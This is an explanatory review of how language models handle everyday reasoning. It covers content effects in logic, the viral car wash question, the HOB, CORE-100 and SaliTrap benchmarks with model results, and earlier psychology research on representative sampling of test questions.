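Reducing the influence of content has a drawback if it also removes something people rely on. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 inferences, including many for which formal logic and everyday understanding give different answers. For example, if someone tells you that you may have cake or fruit, you conclude that you may have cake. This doesn't follow in standard formal logic, because the statement would be true even if only fruit were allowed.

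The table shows how often models gave the everyday answer to five types of inference. It compares four reasoning models with three ordinary models that the researchers asked to work step by step.

| Example | Everyday answer | Formal answer | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Follows | Doesn't follow | 36.3% | 80.0% |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | Follows | Doesn't follow | 2.5% | 41.7% |
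| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | Doesn't follow | Follows | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| 2 + 2 isn't 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside | Doesn't follow | Follows | 1.3% | 40.0% |
| Rain makes the ground wet and the ground isn't wet, so it isn't raining | Follows | Follows | 100% | 100% |

Training seems to cause much of the difference. The two groups include pairs of models built from the same base model and then trained differently. On inferences like those about lying and the blue car, the ordinary version of Qwen3 gave the everyday answer 66.7% of the time and the reasoning version 2.5%. For Olmo 3.1, the figures were 42.5% and 22.5%.

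Telling gpt-oss-120b which standard to use worked only partly. Among the inferences where the everyday and formal answers differ, it gave the everyday answer to 49% when told to answer as people naturally would, and the formal answer to 97% when told to use strict formal logic.

Not all of these answers should count as failures. The basic prompt asked whether one statement "follows from" another, and a logic teacher would mark the formal answers correct. The everyday labels come from the literature in logic, philosophy and linguistics, and Ozeki and colleagues say researchers still need to check them against many people's judgments. The inferences also depend on how people use words like "or" and "might", not on knowledge of soup or doors.

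They do show that a model can ignore too much. Someone at a party who hears "you may have cake or fruit" and then asks whether cake is allowed has not reasoned better than the other guests. A model that takes practical questions this literally could get them wrong.

The purpose of a test therefore decides whether content sensitivity is a fault. The organisers of SemEval-2026 Task 11, a research competition on syllogisms, treat it as one. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), they divide accuracy by a penalty that grows with the content effect:

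$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + CE)}$$

This is reasonable for syllogisms, where the subject should make no difference. In an everyday problem, it is often unclear which details should matter. Changing coffee to stew leaves the stated facts the same, but it changes what Ali is probably doing.

### Is content sensitivity a sign of missing reasoning?

The case against the models is that a solver who reasons should keep the same answer when only an irrelevant fact changes. If replacing a mountain with a painting changes the answer, the solver has used something irrelevant. Razeghi and colleagues similarly thought their arithmetic results raised doubts about how far models are "actually reasoning".

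Lampinen and colleagues reply that this sets a standard people don't meet. People also reason better about familiar situations, and hardly anyone concludes from the card puzzle that people can't reason. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning comes in degrees and varies with content in both people and models. Studdiford and Lupyan agree that sensitivity to content can't distinguish people from models, but they conclude that everyday thinking in both is largely pattern matching.

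People can reason and still show content effects, so these effects don't prove that models can't reason at all. But the comparison with people doesn't show that a model reasoned on any particular occasion. If a person and a model both rely on the association between stew and stoves to answer, wrongly, that the stew gets warmer, neither has worked out the answer from where the stew was.

Studdiford and Lupyan point out that a person who says a painting has moved from north to south can also step back and see that this is wrong. A model that corrected itself in the same way, without a hint about which answer was wrong, would be harder to dismiss as a pattern matcher.

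### Knowing more than one shows

Another reply is that a model may give a bad answer despite having the ability to give a good one. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a person is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A tired accountant who adds up a bill wrongly, for example, still knows how to add.

Several findings suggest that models have abilities they don't always use. In the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues, models that confused validity with truth when they answered immediately mostly stopped when they worked step by step. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues, which found that models learn to reason independently of content but that world knowledge interferes with this reasoning. *DERELAB* (2026) tested confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to a conclusion when the evidence turns against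 it. Some models correctly labelled how new evidence affected a conclusion but still gave the biased answer. The bias nearly vanished when Qwen3-32B used extended thinking.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that reasoned this way, under instructions to ignore whether the statements were realistic, and still defended the believable answer. Like people, a model can use a chain of reasoning to justify an answer it would have given anyway.

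If the distinction between competence and performance is used to excuse every failure as a lapse, no result could show that the ability is missing. The distinction also has to apply equally to people and models. A critic who calls a person's mistake about the vowel rule a lapse can't treat the same mistake by a model as proof that the model lacks the ability.

Good performance is ambiguous too. A model could answer correctly on every subject tested because it has learned a separate pattern for each one. It would then look like an abstract reasoner until someone asked about a subject it had no pattern for.

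### What evidence would separate these views

If a model has a general ability that something is blocking, removing the obstacle should help with all subjects, including unfamiliar ones. If it has many separate patterns instead, the improvement should be uneven, like GPT-4's results on ciphers with shifts of one, two and three. The experiments with step-by-step working don't settle this for syllogisms, because Bertolazzi and colleagues built their arguments from only ten sets of ordinary categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. A stricter test would check whether the content effect disappears just as fully for categories that are rare in training data.

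Experiments on attention heads could study a model's correct answers instead of its human-like ones. Researchers could take questions that the model answers correctly despite misleading content, then switch off its abstraction-sensitive heads. If it started to fail those questions while still answering the easy ones, it had probably been using the abstract relation to overrule the misleading content. If nothing changed, it had probably learned those questions some other way. Outsiders can run this experiment only on open models, which rules out GPT-5.2.

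Changing the training data would test where content effects come from. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy the bad inferences people write down, or may rely on content because it usually helps them predict text, most of which describes believable things. Researchers could train one small model on ordinary text and another on the same text with the faulty arguments removed. If the content effect stayed the same, copying would not be the main cause. Researchers could also add many valid arguments with false conclusions, which should weaken the link between "valid" and "true" if Bertolazzi and colleagues are right about where that link comes from.

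A tester could ask people and models a simple follow-up to the stew question: where was the stew after Ali turned on the stove? Those who say he had put it on the stove assumed a different scene and reasoned correctly from it. But anyone who says it was still on the table, yet expects it to get warmer, has made a real mistake.

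## What did the car wash question show about unstated requirements?

Readers of the story about Ali's stew filled in a fact that it left out, and the answer key marked them wrong. The car wash question, which spread online in February 2026, requires people to fill in a missing fact to answer correctly. A user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car, then wrote, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that all four recommended walking, and that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

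The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. That requirement is a hidden constraint, which means it is unstated but rules out the answer suggested by the most noticeable cue. Here the cue is the short distance, which suggests walking.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Four days after the post, Wunderlich published *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, which describes a larger test by Opper, a company that connects developers to many models. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first try, 42 of the 53 chose "walk". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times.

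| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The five models that were always right were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. The models that chose "walk" gave much the same reasons each time: the distance was short, and walking would save fuel and be better for the environment. Some came close to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the wash but still recommended walking.

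Many people objected that humans would fail too, so Opper had a survey company, Rapidata, ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two choices, and 71.5% said "drive". Seven of the models did better, and GPT-5, with seven right answers in ten, did about as well.

Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person, but the two figures measure different things. GPT-5 gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Each person answered only once, so the survey can't show whether anyone would have changed their answer, though most of those who said "drive" would probably say it every time. The participants also had nothing at stake and, as Wunderlich puts it, "no time to think". In practice, far fewer than 28.5% of drivers would go to a car wash without their car.

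### Is the question fair?

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a social media user who called the question a "stupid and unclear example". A serious argument supports this complaint. People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, and someone standing beside a dirty car has no reason to wonder whether to leave it behind. A cooperative listener might therefore assume something unusual, for instance that the car is already at the car wash, in which case walking is good advice.

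*The Car Wash Test*, a blog post, replies that under the usual rules of conversation, a listener who is told nothing unusual should assume that the car is with its owner, that it runs, and that the owner wants it washed at the place mentioned. An owner whose car was already there would normally say so.

Both arguments are reasonable, but the models' explanations count against the first. Walking saves fuel only if the user could have driven, so a model that gives this reason has assumed that the car is with the user. Most of the models that failed had assumed the ordinary situation but overlooked what it required.

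Jo's experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 support the same conclusion. With no further instructions, the model never answered "drive" in 20 trials. In another condition, Jo gave it a profile of a user who was at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway. This removed any doubt about where the car was, but the model was still right in only 6 of 20 trials. Ambiguity about the car's location may explain some of the wrong answers in the first condition, but it can't explain the 14 wrong answers the model gave with the profile.

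A model could also ask the user what they mean. Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, told IBM's magazine that this "would get annoying really quickly". The models in Opper's test couldn't ask, because they had to pick one of two answers.

### Why "drive" is weak evidence

Some models in Opper's test gave the right answer for reasons unrelated to getting the car to the car wash. Sonar and Sonar Pro, two models from the search company Perplexity, chose "drive" on the first try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. Sonar made the same argument in each of the next ten runs but concluded that the user should walk.

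A model that explains less could answer correctly without showing whether it had considered what has to be at the car wash. It might only have learned that driving is the safe answer to questions about walking or driving. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right ten times out of ten, while the newer and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. The smaller model may have understood the problem better or just favoured driving, and one question isn't enough to tell which.

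Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a second question in *The Model Says Walk*, in which the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The car can then stay at home, so walking is the better choice. A model that recommended driving because the car had to be there should now recommend walking, while one that recommends driving by default will not change its answer.

The two questions are meant to work as a minimal pair, two versions of an item that differ in one relevant fact, which reverses the right answer. Winograd schemas used the same idea. Li and colleagues call the version with the hidden constraint Active and the version without it Removed. They then measure how often a model chooses the action that the constraint requires, such as driving, in each version:

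$$p_A = P(\text{drive} \mid \text{Active}), \qquad p_R = P(\text{drive} \mid \text{Removed})$$

Selectivity is how far the model's choice changes when the hidden constraint is removed:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions. Since "walk" is right in the Removed version, the accuracy there is 1 − *p*<sub>R</sub>:

$$B = \frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

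A model can make two kinds of error. Over-activation is applying the constraint when it is absent, which happens at a rate of *p*<sub>R</sub>. Under-activation is missing the constraint when it is present, at a rate of 1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>. A test that uses only Active questions reports *p*<sub>A</sub>, which differs from the balanced accuracy by

$$p_A - B = \frac{p_R - (1 - p_A)}{2} = \frac{\text{over-activation} - \text{under-activation}}{2}$$

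So the ordinary score is too high whenever a model applies constraints that aren't there more often than it misses real ones. The table compares some imaginary solvers with Claude Opus 4.6, whose results come from a hundred such pairs.

| Solver | *p*<sub>A</sub> | *p*<sub>R</sub> | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
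| Always walks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| Never errs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The solver that always drives answers every Active question correctly, although it ignores the purpose of the trip, and its balanced accuracy is only 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 also answers every Active question correctly, but it clearly does much more than repeat one answer. When the constraint was absent, it still chose the action the constraint would have required in 18.4% of cases, so its balanced accuracy is 9.2 percentage points lower than its perfect Active score.

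These formulas treat both errors as equally bad, but often one is worse. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol but still gets the card, while someone who walks to have the car washed has to go back for the car. A model that recommends driving when in doubt may therefore be giving sensible advice. Selectivity measures whether the model's answer depends on the relevant fact, not how much harm its mistakes would do.

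### What happens as the distance grows

Li and colleagues also studied seven open models, whose internal probabilities researchers can read directly. They moved the car wash from 10 metres away to 100 kilometres away in 14 steps. At each distance *d*, they compared the probabilities of the two answers without letting the model write anything first:

$$s(d) = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive})$$

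A positive score means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". A score of 4.9, for example, means that "walk" is about 134 times as probable. The researchers calculated the same scores for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

If the need to bring the car decided the answer, the car wash score should stay below zero at every distance, and Li and colleagues expected it to form a flat line. If the need for the car were just one consideration among several, the score should follow the coffee shop curve, shifted towards driving by some amount δ:

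$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The second description fitted all seven models better. The two curves had similar shapes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, and the average shift was between 2.0 and 10.1 points towards driving. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Prefers driving for coffee from | Prefers driving to the car wash from |
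|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Of the seven models, only GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to a nearby car wash. But it barely preferred walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift toward driving was enough to produce the right answer. Qwen3-8B shifted much further, by 8.8 points at that distance, and in this sense responded more strongly to the purpose of the trip, but it still recommended walking.

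The curves show that distance affected the answers, but they are weaker evidence about reasoning. Any two curves that fall with distance will correlate fairly well, and a good reasoner's curve doesn't have to be flat. Someone who knows that the car must come along already has a reason to drive at 10 metres. At 10 kilometres they have a second reason, because it is far to walk, and they may well be more confident in their answer.

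The method also measures the answer a model gives without reasoning first. By this measure, GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which it probably wouldn't recommend with time to reason. In Opper's test, where the models wrote out a reason, GPT-OSS-120B was right in only one of ten runs.

### Which requirements do models miss?

To test whether the car wash question was an isolated case, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday decisions. Of these, 142 contain a hidden constraint in its basic form, and most of the others are variations on them. The prompts include something that appeals because it is close, quick, cheap or sounds suitable. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times in their own words, and another model graded the answers.

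On average, the models got 84.2% of the 142 basic problems right. Their accuracy depended heavily on the kind of requirement.

| Hidden constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
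| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

Presence was the hardest kind of unstated requirement for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on it and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%, though both scored above 80% overall. So the viral question represents a wider weakness, but a fairly specific one, since the same models usually accounted for a closed shop or a sofa that was too heavy.

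The last row of the table raises a doubt about the distance study. That study also included a user with a flat tyre, 80 metres from a tyre shop. Li and colleagues counted "drive" as correct, but by their own example the car wasn't fit to drive, and the user could have taken the wheel off and rolled it to the shop.

HOB also varied how tempting the wrong answer was. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. In the car wash problem, the strong, medium and weak cues were distances of 50 metres, a ten-minute walk and two miles. But most people would drive two miles whatever the errand, so a model could get the weak version right without accounting for the need to bring the car.

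HOB can't measure selectivity well, because its versions with and without the constraint differ in too many other ways. They differ in length by ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 pairs that the researchers checked met their later standard for a minimal pair. If a model changes its answer between two versions, it may be responding to one of these other differences rather than to the constraint.

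### A hundred matched pairs

Li and colleagues wrote a second benchmark, CORE-100, to measure selectivity. It contains a hundred scenarios, each in two almost identical versions that differ in length by an average of a quarter of a word. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the better choice, because a lamp is light enough to carry.

The language model Claude drafted the scenarios, but people decided which to keep. Five people judged each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. At least four of the five had to prefer the same action, and the preferred action had to reverse between the versions. The raters also had to be fairly confident and find the text natural enough. Two other people compared the versions side by side to check that only the intended fact had changed.

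Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. The researchers rejected one about replacing a watch battery at a jeweller's, for example, because many jewellers do replace batteries. Another 15 failed even after a rewrite. One of these has the same label, A1-001, as the car wash problem in HOB, so the problem that prompted this research apparently didn't meet the standard for a fair item. Li and colleagues don't record why. The raters may have disagreed about the answer, or one version may have sounded too odd.

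Ten models then chose between two labelled actions, seven times for each version.

| Solver | *p*<sub>A</sub> | *p*<sub>R</sub> | Selectivity | Rank by *p*<sub>A</sub> | Rank by selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1 | 4 |
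| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | | |

Every model applied constraints that were absent more often than it missed ones that were present, so a test with only Active questions would have made all ten look better. It would also have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first instead of fourth. The order of the top five is uncertain because their selectivities are close and the margins of error overlap. The gap between them and GPT-5.4 is much clearer. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 92% of Active cases, but it made the same choice in 31% of cases where the reason for it had been removed.

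Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, but this comparison is biased in favour of people. The same raters selected the items, and a scenario survived only if at least four out of five agreed on each version. For the scenarios that survived, their *p*<sub>A</sub> was therefore at least 0.8 and their *p*<sub>R</sub> at most 0.2. The selection rule alone guaranteed them a selectivity of

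$$0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$$

GPT-5.4 barely exceeded that figure and Llama 4 Scout fell below it, with no such advantage. The raters scored 0.867, which Li and colleagues call an optimistic reference. A new group of people would probably score lower, so other models besides DeepSeek V4 Pro might match them.

Models again missed presence constraints most often. Across the ten models, *p*<sub>A</sub> was 0.73 for presence and at least 0.92 for every other kind. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 47% of the Active versions of presence questions.

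In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 got 96%. Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem is therefore too broad. With only 16 presence scenarios, these scores are imprecise, but they show a large difference between models. The best models' remaining errors were mostly over-activation, which the viral question cannot detect.

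A grader can over-apply a constraint too. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the answers and told it about the hidden constraint, even when it was grading answers to versions without one. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong. When it received only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it made no mistakes on the same answers.

### Can better instructions fix the problem?

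Jo tested which instructions would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer "drive". Telling it to act as an expert adviser didn't help. Its score rose from 0 to 17 out of 20 when Jo told it to work through the situation, task, action and result, a method job applicants use to structure their answers. Adding the user's profile raised the score to 19.

In all 17 correct answers, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it had made the person the main subject. This suggests that the method, which gave the model no new facts, worked by making it state the goal before choosing how to travel.

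The benefit disappeared in a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in 100 of 100 trials when the method was almost its only instruction. Jo then put the same method inside a real interview-coaching product's instructions, which ran to more than 60 lines. The model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

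Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer first and reason afterwards. In one informal test with the product, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the method, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and finally recommended driving. The explanation is plausible, but the two prompts differed in dozens of ways, and Jo didn't test the instructions separately. The study also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the method, so the 100 correct answers don't show how much the method helped that model.

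Neither study checked what happens when the car isn't needed. An instruction that makes a model answer "drive" more often will look like an improvement on the car wash question whether or not the model reasons better. Li and colleagues therefore tested three general instructions on both versions of their hundred scenarios: to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and to break the goal into steps. Across four models, only one of the twelve comparisons showed a reliable gain in selectivity, of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1.

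Listing the conditions slightly lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity, because the model over-applied constraints more often. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most noticeable object or place was unavailable, lowered selectivity far more. DeepSeek R1's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, but its score on the Active versions hardly changed, so a tester who used only those versions would have thought the instruction harmless.

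Instructions may still help, despite these results. Three of the four models already scored above 0.9 on the Active versions, so they had little room to improve there. On HOB, listing the conditions helped GPT-5.4 both on prompts with a constraint and on those without one, as a real improvement should. HOB used free answers and looser pairs, and Li and colleagues can't say which difference explains the disagreement.

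### When a model notices the problem and carries on

In some of Jo's trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. Wu, Xue and colleagues studied this kind of failure on a larger scale in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026). They attribute it to salience bias, in which a model gives too much weight to noticeable but irrelevant details, especially numbers, and too little to what the task requires.

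The SaliTrap benchmark contains 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres underwater. The requests include quantities that invite calculation. To pass, a model has to point out that the request is impossible and not provide a plan that ignores this.

The best of twelve models on SaliTrap, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight scored below 30%. Models also did worse when a request contained more numbers. These scores look much lower than those on CORE-100, but the researchers used a strong model's failures to select and revise the items. They say SaliTrap doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

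Wu and colleagues argue that the models had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it. They took cases in which four models had noticed the impossibility but complied anyway, then asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task. Each model answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. This shows that a model can know a fact and fail to act on it. The result is weaker evidence about cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, because the researchers left those out. Some of those failures may have come from missing knowledge.

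A short instruction to check whether the task was feasible also raised scores on SaliTrap considerably. But every item in SaliTrap is a trap, so a model that objected to every request would get a perfect score. Testing feasible versions of the same requests, such as carrying water in an ordinary spoon, would show whether the instruction made models better at noticing real problems or just more likely to object.

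### Why passing now proves little

Newer models usually answer the car wash question correctly, though the change was uneven. Opper now runs a public service where several models answer the same question. In one undated session, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 all recommended walking, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended driving. In another, Opus 4.8 recommended driving and GPT-5.5 recommended walking. In a third, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both recommended driving. Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash* shows a later group of models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5, all choosing to drive.

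These are single answers to slightly different wordings, so they can't show how reliable any of the models is. They also can't show why the models improved. Claude Fable 5 explained correctly that the car has to be there, but it also called the problem "a classic trick question", so it may have recognised the general form of the puzzle or seen this exact puzzle in training.

Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, told the company's magazine that the example no longer works because it is on Reddit: "It's been learned." She gave no evidence that any particular model had trained on it, and better reasoning could have produced the same improvement. But the question, answer and explanation are now widely available online, which is a clear case of contamination. A model with web search could also look the answer up.

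A wrong answer still shows that a model can miss the requirement, even after months of publicity. A right answer could come from reasoning, memory, a web search or a preference for driving. The gift card version helps to rule out a preference for driving, and it would also detect a model that had memorised only "car wash, so drive". But Li and colleagues have also published that version, so a model could learn both answers.

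A tester could write a pair of questions with the same structure but no car. In the first, a woman at her office wants her living room curtains shortened, and there is a tailor next door. Should she go there at lunch or go home first? She has to go home first, because the curtains are there. In the second, she only wants to ask when the tailor closes, so she can go at lunch. A solver that guesses will get both answers right a quarter of the time, so the tester would need many such pairs.

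## Are problems chosen to mislead a fair test?

The car wash question spread because chatbots got it wrong. People don't share questions about the many short trips for which "it's near, so walk" is good advice, and the researchers who followed up on the car wash question looked for more problems in which the obvious answer fails. Such problems can show that a model makes a certain mistake, but not how often a user would run into it. Psychologists had a similar dispute decades earlier about tests that seemed to show how badly people judge their own knowledge.

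### Sampling situations as well as people

In the early 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik studied how well people judge the size of objects. He stopped a graduate student at random moments in her day, on the street, on campus and at home, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever was most conspicuous to her. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, contrast this with a typical vision experiment, in which a volunteer in a dark room compares squares of light. The dark room gives the experimenter full control, but people rarely face that task in everyday life.

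Brunswik accused psychologists of a double standard because they chose the people they tested carefully but generalised from whatever situations they had invented. He wanted them to use representative sampling, which means choosing test items so that situations appear in the test about as often as they do in the environment of interest.

Herbert Simon compared human decisions to a pair of scissors, with the mind as one blade and the environment as the other. Peter Todd and Gerd Gigerenzer developed the idea under the name ecological rationality (recounted in Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2024, *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*). On this view, a rule of thumb is good or bad only relative to the environment where it is used.

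The validity of a cue measures how good such a rule is. It is the share of cases in which following the cue gives the right answer, out of all the cases where the cue gives an answer:

$$\text{validity} = \frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{right answers} + \text{wrong answers}}$$

Someone guessing which of two German cities is larger could pick the one with a football team in the top league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 people in 1988–89, this guess was right for 91% of the pairs in which only one city had such a team. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) reports this figure and uses city sizes to question a well-known finding about overconfidence.

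### City sizes and trick questions

Many experiments found that people are overconfident about general knowledge. Participants chose between two answers and said how sure they were, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Their average confidence was higher than the percentage of questions they answered correctly.

Gigerenzer and colleagues suspected that the questions were unrepresentative, because quiz writers like surprising facts, such as Rome being farther north than New York. Almost everyone gets this wrong, though the cues they use to place cities work well for most pairs. If people base their confidence on how well a cue usually works, a quiz full of exceptions will lower their accuracy but not their confidence.

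To test this, the researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 people and asked 80 students about all 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 97 new participants and a new sample of cities.

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
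|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, experiment 1 | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| Random city pairs, experiment 1 | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| General knowledge, experiment 2 | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 |
| Random city pairs, experiment 2 | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 |

Overconfidence largely disappeared with the random pairs. The subject had also changed from general knowledge to cities, so the researchers picked out 50 city questions as hard as the general knowledge ones. The students were about as overconfident on those as on general knowledge, so the change of subject did not explain the difference.

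The students also estimated how many answers in each block of 50 they had got right. For general knowledge, they were off by about one. For the random city pairs, they underestimated by about nine, probably because they were used to quizzes and expected more trick questions than they got.

### How far does the result hold?

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that the random pairs were easier. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, regardless of who picks the questions. Griffin and Tversky also found overconfidence on questions about American states, where participants got between 49% and 68% right, depending on the topic.

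In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reviewed 130 sets of results, 35 of which used randomly sampled questions. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 72% with random sampling and 64% in the other 95 sets. Overconfidence was therefore 1 point with random sampling and 9 points without it.

They then compared only hard sets of questions, with 65% correct in each group. Overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones. So question selection mattered even at equal difficulty, but random sampling didn't remove overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues attributed much of the usual link between overconfidence and difficulty to how researchers measure confidence. For example, nobody can report less than 50%, so a reporting error near the bottom of the scale can only make people look too sure. Others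 were unconvinced, and Gideon Keren had already concluded in 1997 that enough studies with carefully randomised questions had found overconfidence.

Researchers who sample at random must also choose what to sample from. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe an experiment in which Austrian students compared the populations of American cities. Ten students got random pairs of cities with more than 200,000 people, and another ten got pairs of cities with more than 400,000.

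| Cities sampled | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 200,000 people | 70.7% | 72.3% | −1.6 |
| Over 400,000 people | 73.6% | 61.5% | 12.1 |

The groups were tiny, but four more groups showed much the same difference. The students had heard of more of the big cities, which made them more confident. But having heard of a city is a poorer guide to its size when all the cities are large. The football cue also gets worse, falling from about 90% among German cities over 100,000 to 65% among those over 300,000. Hoffrage and Hertwig admit they don't know how to find the "right" set of cities. Any sample that represents one set is biased with respect to a larger or smaller one.

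Everyday problems are much harder to sample fairly than German cities, because nobody has a list of practical problems like the list of Germany's cities.

### What would 95% or 0% tell a user?

Suppose the rule "near, so walk" is right for 95 of every 100 short trips. The other five, such as taking the car to be washed, require driving. Driving when you should have walked wastes one minute, and walking when you needed the car wastes thirty. These numbers and the three solvers below are invented. The careful solver considers what each trip requires but has a one in ten chance of getting any trip wrong.

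| Solver | Score on a representative sample | Score on the exceptions alone | Minutes lost per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always walks if it's near | 95% | 0% | 150 |
| Careful, with slips | 90% | 90% | 24.5 |
| Always drives | 5% | 100% | 95 |

The 95% score estimates how often the solver's advice will be right for a user whose trips resemble the sample. Only the 0% score shows that the solver never considers what the trip is for, but a user who saw that score alone might stop taking advice that is nearly always good.

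The representative sample gives the highest score to the solver that follows a single cue, and the exceptions give it to the solver that always answers "drive". Neither solver changes its answer when the relevant fact changes, so scoring matched pairs of questions, as Li and colleagues did after the car wash question, exposes both.

If *e* is the share of exceptions in a user's life, and *a* and *b* are a solver's accuracy on ordinary trips and on exceptions, its overall accuracy is

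$$A = (1 - e)\,a + e\,b$$

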